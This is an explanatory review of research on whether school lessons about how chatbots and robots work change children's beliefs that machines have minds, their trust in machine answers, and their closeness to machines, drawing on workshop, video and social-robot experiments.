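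ELIZA follows only rules that a person wrote, while a language model uses probabilities learned from training text, and nobody writes rules for its individual replies. A pupil who assumes that ChatGPT is a bigger ELIZA will think it follows a script, as 21% of the surveyed adults did. Aniefuna's article also blurs the difference by naming training data as what the pupils' bots lacked. Adding training data to such a bot would do nothing unless someone also replaced its rules with a model that could learn.

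A pupil who has built such a bot knows that a process with no understanding of sympathy can produce a sympathetic question. This lesson does carry over to any chatbot, however it works, so "it asked how I was feeling" is not enough to show that a machine cares.

ELIZA may be a weak demonstration for today's children, though. Weizenbaum thought the program showed how easy it is to create "the illusion of understanding", but the New York pupils saw almost at once that it didn't understand them, so there was no illusion to dispel. Someone who finds ELIZA stupid and ChatGPT useful could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT has whatever ELIZA lacked. Many of the pupils kept trusting ChatGPT, partly because it worked better and partly because, as one put it, "Smart people built it". They were talking about schoolwork, so this was trust in ChatGPT's answers, not personal trust.

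### Changing the verbs

The Raspberry Pi Foundation means its advice on vocabulary for every lesson about AI. Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students’ mental models of AI* asks teachers not only to replace human verbs with technical ones but also to put people back into the sentence. A teacher who follows this advice might make these two changes:

- "The smart speaker listens to your question and understands it" becomes "The smart speaker records your voice and sends it to a computer, which analyses the recording and predicts a response."
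- "The AI learned to recognise dogs" becomes "Developers trained the model to detect dogs."

The second change removes a human verb and also makes the developers the subject. The Raspberry Pi Foundation worries that describing what "AI does" distracts pupils from the people who design these systems and decide how to use them. That is a good reason for the rule even if it doesn't change what pupils believe about whether AI has feelings.

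The argument that it does have this effect is weaker. The foundation reasons that someone who believes AI can think might also believe it has emotions. Some people surely do, but many children, like the German primary pupils, seem to believe that AI thinks without believing that it has emotions. Teaching such children not to say "it thinks" would not change their view of whether it has feelings.

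Describing models in human terms may also help younger children learn. The foundation itself accepts that this can help them understand complicated science, and that stories are useful. *Artificial intelligence curriculum for primary and secondary schools*, from the Czech project AI dětem, teaches word probabilities through a story about two robots, Ju and Pi, who use a language model to find out why their cat is sad. A trial comparing classes taught with and without human terms could show whether such characters do any harm, but the foundation cites none.

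Avoiding human verbs does not guarantee a correct explanation either. In the foundation's own model description, a language model breaks a prompt into pieces and "compares it to a vast dataset of text". A pupil could easily conclude that the chatbot looks through stored books whenever she asks a question. In fact, training adjusts a huge set of numbers, and the model uses those numbers to calculate its probabilities without going back to the text.

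Experience AI's *Large language models (LLMs) (11-14)*, which the foundation developed with Google DeepMind, has a separate part on the difference between search engines and chatbots. This difference has become harder to teach because many chatbots can now search the web and add the results to the text they predict from. The children at the science museum in 2023 wrongly thought ChatGPT searched the web, but a child who says so today may be right. Swift has an activity for this as well. One person plays the search tool, and when a trigger word comes up, the others stop generating text until that person hands them a result.

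### From "it predicts words" to "it has no feelings"

Many lessons go straight from how a chatbot works to what it lacks. Oak National Academy's *Chatbot applications and other LLMs*, a lesson for English pupils aged 14 and 15, corrects the idea that language models understand what they are saying. Its explanation is that they predict the most likely next word, "not because they understand the content like a human does". The Raspberry Pi Foundation similarly goes from the probable order of words to the conclusion that chatbots are not sentient. Written out in full, the argument about feelings has three steps:

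1. A chatbot produces its replies by repeatedly predicting the next word.
2. Nothing that produces its replies in this way has feelings.
3. So a chatbot has no feelings.

The dice and the small models support the first step, but none of the activities tests the second, which is the extra premise. A teacher could defend it by arguing that feelings need a living body, a brain, or something at stake for the one who feels. These are serious arguments, but they come from biology and philosophy, and a pupil could accept or reject any of them without knowing how language models work.

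The explanation never mentions feelings, but this doesn't justify the second step. An account of a mother's speech in terms of her cells wouldn't mention feelings either, though she has them. The explanation also doesn't rule out understanding. To predict reliably what comes after "347 × 12 =" and every similar sum, a model has to do something that amounts to multiplication. A good enough predictor might therefore need some kind of understanding, so prediction and understanding are not strict alternatives, though the Oak explanation suggests they are.

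A child might roll dice in class to pick each word from a grid, based only on the previous word, and produce "The dog can see the dog run". Her teacher tells her that ChatGPT works the same way. At home, ChatGPT explains her algebra homework and asks a sensible question about where she got stuck. She may sense that the grid leaves something out, even if she can't say what, and she would be right, since a large model takes account of far more than the previous word. Once she sees that the lesson understated what a chatbot can do, she may also doubt what it taught about whether chatbots have feelings.

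A language model's skill at algebra is hardly evidence that it has feelings, but children could easily think it is if their teacher presented "it doesn't understand" and "it doesn't feel" as a single lesson with a single reason. It would be safer to teach the two claims separately, and to say openly that the claim about feelings rests on more than next-word prediction.

Some children have already read in a chatbot's replies that it has no feelings before they take any lesson. The 14-year-old at the museum who thought ChatGPT was connected to Google correctly predicted how it would answer a personal question: "It'll say I don't have any feelings". She had learned this from its disclaimers, and she was helping to choose a new name for it at the time. A 12-year-old in the same group had read in its replies that it was an AI model, "but I don't know what it is". A lesson on word prediction would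 fill a gap in these girls' understanding, but they would already know the part about feelings.

### Warning children about the pull to see a mind

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) propose teaching students about themselves as well as about the machine. They argue that people have a strong tendency to detect beings that act on purpose, because mistaking the wind for a lion was safer for our ancestors than the reverse. Conversation triggers this tendency especially well. In one experiment they cite, babies aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a furry box that beeped in reply. When the box then turned to one side, the babies looked that way, as they would have followed a person's gaze.

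Expectations matter too. In another experiment, people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, although there were none. Mist led to more false sightings, but what people had been told had the largest effect. Those who believed they had a 95% chance of meeting someone reported beings more often than those who believed the chance was 5%. If expectations can lead people to perceive an agent where there is none, a warning that lowers them might help.

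The proposed lesson is based on "prebunking", in which people see a weakened example of misinformation and learn how it misleads before they encounter misinformation elsewhere. A teacher would explain how language models work and that they sometimes produce made-up information. She would then show the class an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* that is mostly right but discusses a scene that isn't in the play, and point out the error. She might also explain that people tend to see minds in things, which can lead them to trust a chatbot too much.

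The last part avoids the gap in the three-step argument because it makes no claim about what a next-word predictor can or can't feel. It may also hold up better at home. Suppose a boy has learned only that a chatbot is "just predicting words", and then he feels sure that it cares about him. His experience seems to contradict the lesson. If his teacher had told him to expect that feeling, because people get it even from a beeping box, the same experience would confirm what he had learned. He would have a reason to give the feeling less weight, though not proof that the chatbot doesn't care, since such feelings are sometimes right.

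Reinecke and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they say it needs research. Their evidence that prebunking works comes from misinformation about subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where a teacher can show that a claim is false. The *Hamlet* exercise is similar because anyone can check the play, but it addresses trust in answers. A teacher has nothing so easy to check when addressing the feeling that a chatbot cares. The proposal is also for students in general, and a primary teacher would need something simpler than *Hamlet*, such as a cartoon of two shapes that seem to chase each other.

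## What the lessons change in children's beliefs and trust

Researchers could test whether a lesson on next-word prediction changes beliefs by teaching it to a randomly chosen half of a group of classes, teaching the rest something else, and then asking everyone what a chatbot can think and feel. Researchers have done something close to this with adults. The main workshop studies with children are weaker because they compare pupils' answers before and after a workshop that all of them attended. Any change could come from the explanation, the hours spent playing with the machine, or having seen the questions before.

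### Children who built chatbots

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops whose chatbots were most like those children use today. In these workshops, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 made 119 chatbots that ran on commercial language models. Each learner gave a chatbot a purpose, a personality and some rules, and used sliders to set how confident, formal and assertive it should sound and how open it should be about its limits. The learners tested their chatbots, tried their classmates' and made changes. The older learners also had sessions on how generative AI works and why chatbots make things up.

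Only the older pupils filled in surveys. Of these, 24 pupils aged 10 to 13 attended a two-day camp, and 15 aged 14 to 18 took five online sessions. At the camp, self-rated understanding of AI rose (*d* = 1.07), as did self-rated awareness of made-up answers (*d* = 1.27). The online group also made large gains. But pupils rated themselves on statements such as "I understand how chatbots work", and most people would rate themselves higher after two days on any subject.

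The survey had one statement about anthropomorphism: "I sometimes treat AI chatbots as if they have human feelings or thoughts." Agreement rose in both age groups, though neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and 0.13).

This is poor evidence that the workshops made anthropomorphism worse. The statement is about whether pupils treat chatbots socially, not whether they believe chatbots have minds, and a pupil might agree more strongly after the workshop only because she had begun to notice how she treats chatbots. The task also encouraged pupils to treat chatbots socially. They spent hours deciding what character a chatbot should have, and five of the 75 chatbots these two groups made were personal companions. A lesson in which pupils roll dice to choose words could have a different effect.

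The groups were small, too. A before-and-after comparison of 24 pupils has a good chance of detecting a change of about 0.6 or more but can easily miss a smaller one. The workshops may have slightly reduced how socially pupils treated chatbots, or increased it. A large reduction is unlikely, even though the pupils felt they understood chatbots much better.

To study trust, Ozturk and colleagues looked at the chatbots pupils built. On a scale from 1 to 3, the chatbots made by pupils aged 10 to 13 had an average confidence setting of 2.62, against 2.29 for the teenagers'. The teenagers' chatbots averaged higher for openness about their limits (2.59 against 2.28). Many of the younger pupils built chatbots that sounded sure, even though they had just learned that chatbots can sound sure and be wrong.

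Of the 34 chatbots the younger pupils made for fun, ten were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who had built a science chatbot and a chatbot that gave false answers, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. That is a sensible use of the word, since people also call a car trustworthy if it starts every morning. But it is different from trusting a chatbot's answers, so a researcher who asked this pupil to rate the false chatbot's trustworthiness would have recorded a misleadingly high score.

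The youngest children had a different idea of trust. A teacher reported that one child couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten everyone's picnic. The child was judging the honesty and kindness of a character in a story, which is closer to personal trust, and explaining probabilities would not address that judgment.

### Children who programmed Alexa

Before chatbots became common, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran workshops in which pupils programmed Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) describes five online sessions, each two and a half hours long, with 47 pupils aged 11 to 18 from American schools with many low-income families. The pupils joined blocks of code to make Alexa greet people, multiply numbers and run a project of their own. They also learned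 the difference between an assistant that follows written rules and one that learns from examples.

The researchers predicted that pupils who understood the logic behind Alexa would find it less intelligent, less alive, less human-like and less friendly, and would feel less close to it. The pupils rated Alexa from 1 to 7 near the start and again at the end:

| Rating of Alexa | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
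| Intelligent | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Closeness | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Friendly | 6.0 | no significant change |
| Trustworthy | 5.3 | no significant change |
| Human-like | 4.2 | no significant change |
| Alive | 2.9 | no significant change |

None of the predicted falls appeared. The only two reliable changes were rises, and neither looks like chance (p = 0.003 for each). Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that the pupils found Alexa more complex than they had supposed, and felt closer to it because it now depended on their work. There are simpler explanations for the closeness. The pupils had spent a week with Alexa, those in the first of the two groups had received a free speaker, and people tend to grow fond of things they have helped to make.

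After the workshop, fewer pupils defined AI as something like a human, and more used words such as "program" and "learn". But their average rating of Alexa's human-likeness hardly changed, although at 4.2 it had plenty of room to fall. Pupils with more programming experience before the workshop also tended to rate Alexa as more human-like. This is only a correlation, but it's the opposite of what one would expect if knowing how to program weakened the impression that Alexa has a mind.

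*Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about trust, drawing on later workshops for children, who were 14 on average, and their parents. The families came from eight countries, and most participants lived in the United States or Indonesia. On the first day they programmed Alexa to answer questions about carbon footprints, and on the second they discussed technology's effects on society. Forty-nine people completed at least one survey.

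The participants rated voice assistants on a five-point scale between friend and co-worker, and their average answer moved slightly towards friend (from 3.58 to 3.24, p = 0.039). The result pools children with parents, so it's unclear how much the children's answers changed. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2022), another paper on the same workshops, found that the children saw voice assistants as warmer, more human-like and more dependable than their parents did.

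About a quarter of the written answers mentioned a change in trust after the programming. People most often attributed the change to learning where the assistant's information comes from. The researchers sorted the reasons using a common model that divides trust into competence, integrity, predictability and benevolence. Among the children, 47% of the reasons concerned integrity, 40% predictability and 13% competence. Among the parents, 54% concerned competence.

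No participant mentioned benevolence, the belief that the assistant means well, and none wrote that learning to program Alexa had changed whether they thought it cared about them. Some of the children's reasons about integrity may have touched on personal trust, since integrity includes honesty. The percentages come from few answers, and participants may not have thought of benevolence because they were explaining their trust in a machine that had just calculated a carbon footprint.

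Trust didn't change in the same direction for everyone. Participants who had never learned about AI before came to think that voice assistants are right more often, while those from rich Western countries came to think Alexa less competent. Both results are only just significant and come from many comparisons, so neither is reliable on its own. A rise in trust among beginners would still make sense, because someone who has written a small program and heard Alexa read out the correct total has some evidence that Alexa works. When asked why they did or didn't trust assistants to be correct, 72% of participants gave reasons for distrust before the programming and 64% did afterwards.

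A lesson about the uses of technology may lower children's trust more than one about how it works. Van Brummelen and colleagues cite lessons on social robots by Daniella DiPaola, for children aged 9 to 12. Children who took the part on technology's effects on society generally trusted the robot less afterwards.

### Children who trained a machine

The best evidence that a lesson can make children see a machine as less of a person comes from a younger group. In *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change* (Druga and Ko, 2021), 52 children aged 7 to 12 spent four weeks in after-school programmes in Massachusetts. They played with Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo, and then trained their own programs. In one activity, they typed in examples of funny and serious messages until the computer could sort new ones. In another, they showed a webcam their hands making rock,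 paper and scissors. These programs sort things into categories and don't write sentences, so the children learned how a machine learns from examples but not how a chatbot composes a reply.

The researchers asked children questions about each machine and had them answer by putting a sticker near "yes", "maybe" or "no". They collected answers both before and after the lessons at only three of the four sites, because snow closed the fourth on the last day. After the lessons, more children said that the machine would not remember them (p = 0.004). Fewer said it was friendly (p = 0.017), but this missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 set to account for testing five questions. There was no significant change in whether children thought the machines were smart or understood them, and no change in whether they thought the machines told the truth.

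Druga and Ko describe the children as "still anthropomorphizing, but often less trusting in machine intelligence", but the sticker results fit this description poorly. The children in this study grew more doubtful of the machines' social qualities, such as remembering someone and being friendly, so something like mind attribution decreased. Their trust in the machines' answers did not change, as they believed the machines were as truthful as before.

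It is hard to judge how much the children's answers changed. The statistical test treated the answers before and after as if they came from different children. The children also debated the questions with one another, so a few persuasive nine-year-olds could have changed a whole group's answers. Doubting that a machine will remember you isn't always an improvement. If a chatbot stores notes about a child, she would be wrong to think it won't remember her, and she might tell it more than she should.

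The children's remarks are more informative than the stickers. A seven-year-old said of one machine that "he looks like he has feelings, but he might not". Another child thought that people had programmed Alexa "so she acts nice". This child still used the human words "she" and "nice" but gave the credit to the programmers, which is the change that the Raspberry Pi Foundation's advice on vocabulary aims for.

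The same idea can also increase trust in answers. An eight-year-old said that Jibo was "programmed to always tell the truth". Learning about training can even lead a child towards attributing a mind to computers. A child of seven and a half reasoned that if a computer knows how to learn, "it could probably think like a person", and that someday a person in your house could be a robot. This is an understandable inference from a lesson about machines that learn.

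Results for even younger children are mixed. Van Brummelen and colleagues mention studies in which kindergarten children built a robot's behaviour themselves. One found that the children's language became less anthropomorphic, but another found that they moved from technological to psychological explanations of the robot.

### Three videos about language models

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of a lesson on next-word prediction, but with American adults. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos of under five minutes, or no video. All three videos explained that language models learn from huge amounts of text. One then presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions.

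The machine video closely resembles a school lesson. A narrator explains next-word prediction with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach" or "waterpark". The narrator never says that a language model has no feelings, so if the video changed viewers' beliefs about feelings, they could not simply have been repeating what they were told.

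The narrator of the companion video makes strong claims about language models' capacities, comparing talking to one with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you" and ending by calling the models "social and intelligent beings".

Everyone then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues sorted these into three groups, although their "emotional" group is broader than its name, since it includes free will, intentions and self-awareness. The averages were:

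| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, even when the researchers left out the five capacities its narrator had mentioned. People who watched the machine video, which explained quite accurately how a language model produces sentences, attributed about as much of a mind to it as people who watched no video.

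The machine video may not have lowered ratings of feelings because they were already low. They averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so they could have fallen by only about 0.6 of a point. There is much more room for a drop among the five- and six-year-olds who talked to the red panda chatbot, and the same video might work on them. But a low starting point can't explain the result for thinking, because ratings of cognitive capacities were well above the middle of the scale and the video didn't lower those either.

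The video's wording may have helped keep them up. The narrator explains "attention", a calculation that relates the words in a text to one another, by telling viewers that they "paid attention" to clues in the phrase about summer and that a language model works similarly. A viewer could fairly take this as evidence that the model does something like thinking. Many school lessons also include a plain statement that language models do not feel or care, but none of the experiment's videos did.

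People who watched the machine video reported warmer feelings about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7), and more confidence that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Feeling warmly towards a technology is different from feeling close to a particular chatbot, but this is another case in which people liked a machine more after learning how it works, as the pupils who programmed Alexa did.

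Trust in answers was highest among people who watched the tool video (4.77) and lowest among those who watched the companion video (4.31), with the machine video and no-video groups in between. The companion video led people to see the most mind in language models, but its viewers may have thought of a companion as someone to talk to, not someone to look things up for them.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each one, they read a reply from an invented chatbot called Theta. The replies could be right or wrong, and some contradicted themselves. For example, Theta might say that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then add that diving there is completely banned.

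The companion video again affected mind attribution. Overall, the videos made no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was about three times in four in every group. The machine video affected this behaviour only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen that video then agreed with Theta 57% of the time, against 62% for all participants together. In the statistical model, their agreement dropped more steeply from consistent to contradictory replies than it did among people who saw no video.

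This is a modest gain. Half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer, so agreeing with them less often was more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. Half of the consistent replies were wrong, yet people who had seen the machine video agreed with them 87% of the time, no less often than the others. A short explanation of how language models work may help people notice when a chatbot contradicts itself, but chatbots can also be wrong without contradicting themselves.

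### Spotting mistakes

Children check what chatbots tell them, but not always in a way that would reveal a problem. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) watched 63 pupils at an American school use a chatbot that answered questions about space, dinosaurs and trainers. About a third were around seven years old, and the rest were 12 to 14. The pupils used the chatbot in small groups for three to ten minutes, with no lesson beforehand. They generally trusted it and described it as "smart" and "knowledgeable".

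Some of the pupils tested the chatbot first. A girl of about twelve asked it questions she already knew the answers to, such as how big a *Tyrannosaurus rex* was and which dinosaurs could fly. When it got them right, she concluded that it was a reliable source. This is a sensible way to judge a person's knowledge, but it works less well with a language model, because the facts a twelve-year-old already knows are likely to appear many times in the training text. The model is most reliable on those facts, so its correct answers are weaker evidence that it will get a more obscure question right. A lesson on next-word prediction could help if the teacher used it to explain why a chatbot can be right about *Tyrannosaurus* and wrong about the history of the girl's village.

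Ozturk and colleagues gave pupils practice by planting mistakes in a chatbot's replies. Their platform checked how clear, specific and coherent each pupil's instructions were. If the instructions fell short on any of these, the platform rewrote the replies to be fluent but wrong, without telling the pupil. It stopped once the instructions improved.

Pupils met errors this way, but the design may also have taught them something misleading. One pupil at the camp, whose chatbot kept making things up, added a rule that it should always double-check its information. The pupil said this "helped a lot" and noted that the chatbot's displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. The rule may really have helped, or it may only have made the instructions good enough for the platform to stop inserting mistakes. Outside the workshop, a chatbot can write that it has double-checked an answer and still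 be wrong.

A teenager in the online group drew a better lesson from the sliders. With confidence and assertiveness set high, the chatbot refused to accept that it had made a mistake. With both at medium, it gave way and corrected itself. The pupil could hear how much of a chatbot's certainty is a matter of style, which is worth knowing. (A chatbot that gives way easily may also abandon a right answer when the pupil is the one who is wrong.)

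Changing the chatbot's tone can help more directly than teaching its users. Ozturk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tiffany Li and others in which learners often missed a chatbot's errors because they trusted it too much and had too much to read. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty, learners accepted fewer wrong answers.

Children may know that a chatbot can be wrong and still rely on it, as the Swedish eight-year-olds did, but they don't trust machines indiscriminately. In a 2024 study by Teresa Flanagan and colleagues, school-age children were more sceptical than adults of robots that had given inaccurate information, and the scepticism increased with age. The children had reason to doubt those particular robots, whereas a general warning that chatbots can be wrong provides no evidence about the answer on the screen.

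### Which changes more easily

On this evidence, lessons change teenagers' and adults' trust in a machine's answers more readily than their beliefs about whether it has a mind, although a lesson can raise trust as well as lower it. This makes sense because a lesson can show pupils where a machine's information comes from and let them find errors in its answers, which helps them judge whether those answers are right. Rolling dice or training a small program gives them much less evidence about whether a machine feels anything.

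Part of the second experiment with Theta supports this. Half of the participants rated the mental capacities of language models before answering the factual questions, and half did so afterwards, when they had worked with Theta and seen it contradict itself. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who gave their ratings afterwards rated cognitive capacities lower (5.41 against 5.83). The tool video group showed a similar difference. Ratings of emotional capacities did not differ reliably. People seem to have treated Theta's contradictions as evidence about how well language models reason, but not about whether they have emotions.

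Druga and Ko's study is the main exception, because the children changed their views of the machines' friendliness and memory but not their belief in the machines' truthfulness. Those children were also the youngest, so they may have had more anthropomorphic beliefs to lose and less reason to think that a program could be wrong. If so, the order in which the links change depends on age, and a lesson could affect seven-year-olds in ways it wouldn't affect fourteen-year-olds. One study is not enough to establish that.

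As children grow up, their trust in a machine also seems to depend less on how human they think it is. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Stefanie Hoehl and others, who concluded in 2024 that older children are less influenced by a machine's human-like features but more likely to trust the information it gives them. For example, a twelve-year-old who no longer believes that Alexa gets lonely may be more likely than her younger brother to copy down its answers.

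## Robot experiments that separate belief, trust and closeness

Researchers who study AI lessons have rarely asked children how close they felt to the machine. Those who study social robots, which interact with people in a personal way, ask more often because they want to know whether children make friends with robots. They can also give every child the same short meeting with the same robot, change only what the child hears about it, and measure belief, trust and closeness separately.

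Many of these studies are small, though. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) reviewed 86 of them and found a median sample of 27 children. With 27 children split into two groups, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 1.1 or more, so a study that finds no difference may have missed quite a large one.

### Early attempts to explain the robot

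In the summer of 2001, 60 children aged 8 to 13 met Kismet and Cog, two humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues call these robots "relational artifacts", objects that present themselves as having states of mind. After children had met a robot, the researchers explained its technology and let them control it. According to the summary in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), the explanation did not disturb the children's feelings of companionship and barely changed how alive or human-like they thought the robot was.

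Bumby and Dautenhahn had found much the same with children of similar ages. The children watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked, but still said it had feelings and free will.

Both studies tested explanations of how the robots work. Such an explanation doesn't by itself rule out a mind, so the children's answers were not necessarily confused. The studies could also have missed small changes in belief. Turkle and colleagues asked open questions, such as whether the robot was alive, and a child who has gone from very sure to fairly sure will still answer yes. Bumby and Dautenhahn interviewed children in groups and thought this might have influenced the children's answers.

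*Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent or as a Machine*, by Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, describes an experiment with 22 American children aged 3 to 7. Each child played for about ten minutes with Tega, a fluffy robot that a researcher controlled remotely. An adult introduced Tega to half of the children as "your new friend", but called it "the robot" and "it" with the others.

Answers about Tega did not differ between the groups. All the children said it could be happy, 74% said it could think, and 94% said it could be their friend. One child said a robot could think only "if you make it with brains".

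Van Straten and colleagues count this as another case in which telling children about a robot's machine nature had no effect. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the adult never said how Tega worked or what it lacked, and only avoided treating it as a person. It tested a change of vocabulary, much like the one the Raspberry Pi Foundation recommends. With about 11 children in each group, it could have detected only a very large effect.

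The wording may have affected the children's behaviour. Six of the 11 parents in the "friend" group remarked, without being asked, that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, and none in the other group did. But the recordings showed no reliable difference in how much the children talked. Children who had heard the machine introduction looked at Tega more while it showed them odd pictures (46% of the time against 34%), and less during one of its turns in a sorting game (20% against 49%). Kory Westlund and colleagues think these differences in gaze may reflect how the children unconsciously saw the robot. They may also be due to chance, since the study compared many behaviours and the difference reversed between tasks.

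### Fourteen interruptions

Van Straten and colleagues suspected that earlier explanations had addressed the wrong beliefs. Children in those studies had said that robots could think, feel and choose, but the adults had mostly told them that robots were machines. The researchers therefore wrote explanations to tell children directly that robots lack such capacities. They chose five from philosophical work on what makes someone a person: intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, an identity, and understanding of other people.

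They tested the explanations with 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9, leaving out nine others who had taken a philosophy course on social robots the week before. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant controlled it remotely, and most of the children didn't notice.

An adult sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With a random half of the children, she added neutral facts, and with the other half she explained something Nao couldn't do. When Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, she told the first group that there are many kinds of every colour, and the second that "robots don't have favorite things". When Nao mentioned being happy about winning a match, she told the first group about Dutch football fans dressing in orange, and the second that Nao is made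 of plastic and wires and can't be happy or sad. The two scripts were almost the same length, and Nao's own words were the same for both groups.

Some of the interruptions demonstrated Nao's limits. After Nao asked a question meant to be answered with "fries" or "pancakes", the adult told the child to try "pizza", and Nao couldn't respond properly. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it kept talking.

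A second assistant then asked each child to rate statements about Nao from 1 to 5. In the table, *d* is calculated from the published averages and spreads, and a positive *d* means the explanations lowered the score.

| What the children rated | Explanations of what Nao lacks | Neutral facts | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and has feelings | 1.60 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Nao is like a person and not a machine | 2.22 | 3.53 | 2.15 |
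| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | 1.35 |
| Nao is similar to me | 1.89 | 2.74 | 1.19 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 | 0.37 |
| Personal trust | 3.89 | 4.33 | 0.58 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 | 0.19 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant.

A *d* of about 3 is very large and means that the two groups' scores hardly overlapped. But the questions in the first row closely matched what the adult had just said. Children heard that Nao can't be happy or sad and can't think on its own, and then rated "Nao can be happy and angry" and "Nao can think for itself". Some of the difference could come from children repeating the adult's words.

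The researchers saw this problem and also asked questions that were further from the script. Answers changed less when the questions were less like the adult's words. The second row comes from one such set of questions, where the effect was smaller but still very large. The researchers also showed each child a nine-point line with a drawing of two people at one end and a machine at the other, and asked where Nao belonged. Children who had heard the explanations put it at 6.00 on average, and the others put it at 5.03 (*d* of about 0.57). The middle of the line is 5, so children who had just denied that Nao could think or feel placed it only slightly nearer the machine than the people.

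The experiment also tested more than capacity explanations, although its title suggests otherwise. Five of the 14 interruptions refer to Nao's computer, and one explains only that Nao can do its dance because someone put the rules there. The children therefore got capacity explanations, some mechanism explanations, and demonstrations. The combination greatly changed what they said about Nao's mind, but the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. That would take a third group who heard only how Nao works.

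Personal trust fell moderately, though the average stayed close to 4 out of 5. Children rated, for instance, whether they felt that Nao was honest and could keep a secret. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children may have come to doubt that Nao meant well, or may have thought it was hiding something because the adult kept revealing limits that Nao never mentioned. The scores were much more spread out in this group than in the other, so some children may have lost a lot of trust while others lost none.

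### How much closeness could have changed

Van Straten and colleagues conclude more than their numbers support when they say that the explanations did not affect closeness and that children's feelings of friendship with the robot seem to be independent of how they perceive it.

The average closeness scores were 3.75 and 3.89, a difference of 0.14. Dividing that by the typical spread of scores within the groups, 0.73, gives a *d* of about 0.19, which is small but in the direction the researchers predicted.

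An estimate from 144 children is imprecise. With 72 in each group, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/72), or 0.17. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.14 to 0.52. The results are therefore compatible with a slight rise in closeness, no change, or a moderate fall.

A larger experiment could tell these apart. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% significance threshold), each group needs about 15.7/*d*² children, which is about 435 for a *d* of 0.19. With 72 per group, the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

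The researchers calculated beforehand that 128 children would be enough to detect a *d* of 0.5, which was plenty for the effects on belief. But an effect on closeness should be smaller if it occurs only through changes in belief and trust, so the sample may have been too small to detect it.

The data therefore support only the claim that closeness fell far less than mind attribution did, even at the top of the interval, and not that closeness was unaffected. Going by the best estimates, trust changed about a fifth as much as mind attribution, and closeness about a third as much as trust. This pattern would result if mind attribution weakly affected trust and trust weakly affected closeness, although the experiment can't show that one change caused the next.

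### When children know about the operator

In the 2020 experiment, Nao's conversation depended on a person at a computer, and the children learned this only afterwards. *The wizard and I* (2022) reports what happened when children knew about the operator from the start. The study involved 168 children aged 7 to 10, who each met Nao once.

Children who knew that a person was controlling Nao saw it as less autonomous and anthropomorphized it less. So explaining where a robot's behaviour comes from can change children's beliefs about it, despite the failure of the earlier studies. Some explanations make it easier than others to draw conclusions about a robot's mind. Even a young child can see that a robot isn't choosing its own words if a person is choosing them. The explanation that a language model "estimates which word is likely to come next" has no such obvious implication.

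Knowing about the operator did not significantly change trust or closeness. The comparison had about 84 children on each side, so it could easily have missed a small effect on closeness. It would very probably have detected a fall in trust as large as the one found in 2020, so revealing the operator seems to affect trust less than denying that the robot has human capacities.

The children may also have trusted the person controlling the robot. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes an experiment in which people rated a remote-controlled robot as more human-like than one that supposedly acted on its own, perhaps because they were judging its operator. The Dutch children instead anthropomorphized the remote-controlled robot less, but thinking about the operator could still explain why their trust held up. A child who knows that a friendly adult is choosing Nao's words has a good reason to trust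 them. No such adult chooses an ordinary chatbot's words, so this result is a poor guide to what a lesson about chatbots would do.

### When the robot explains itself

In *Transparent robots* (2023), also from the University of Amsterdam, the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The other children met the robot without hearing this. Those who heard it trusted the robot less, and this time they also felt less close to it.

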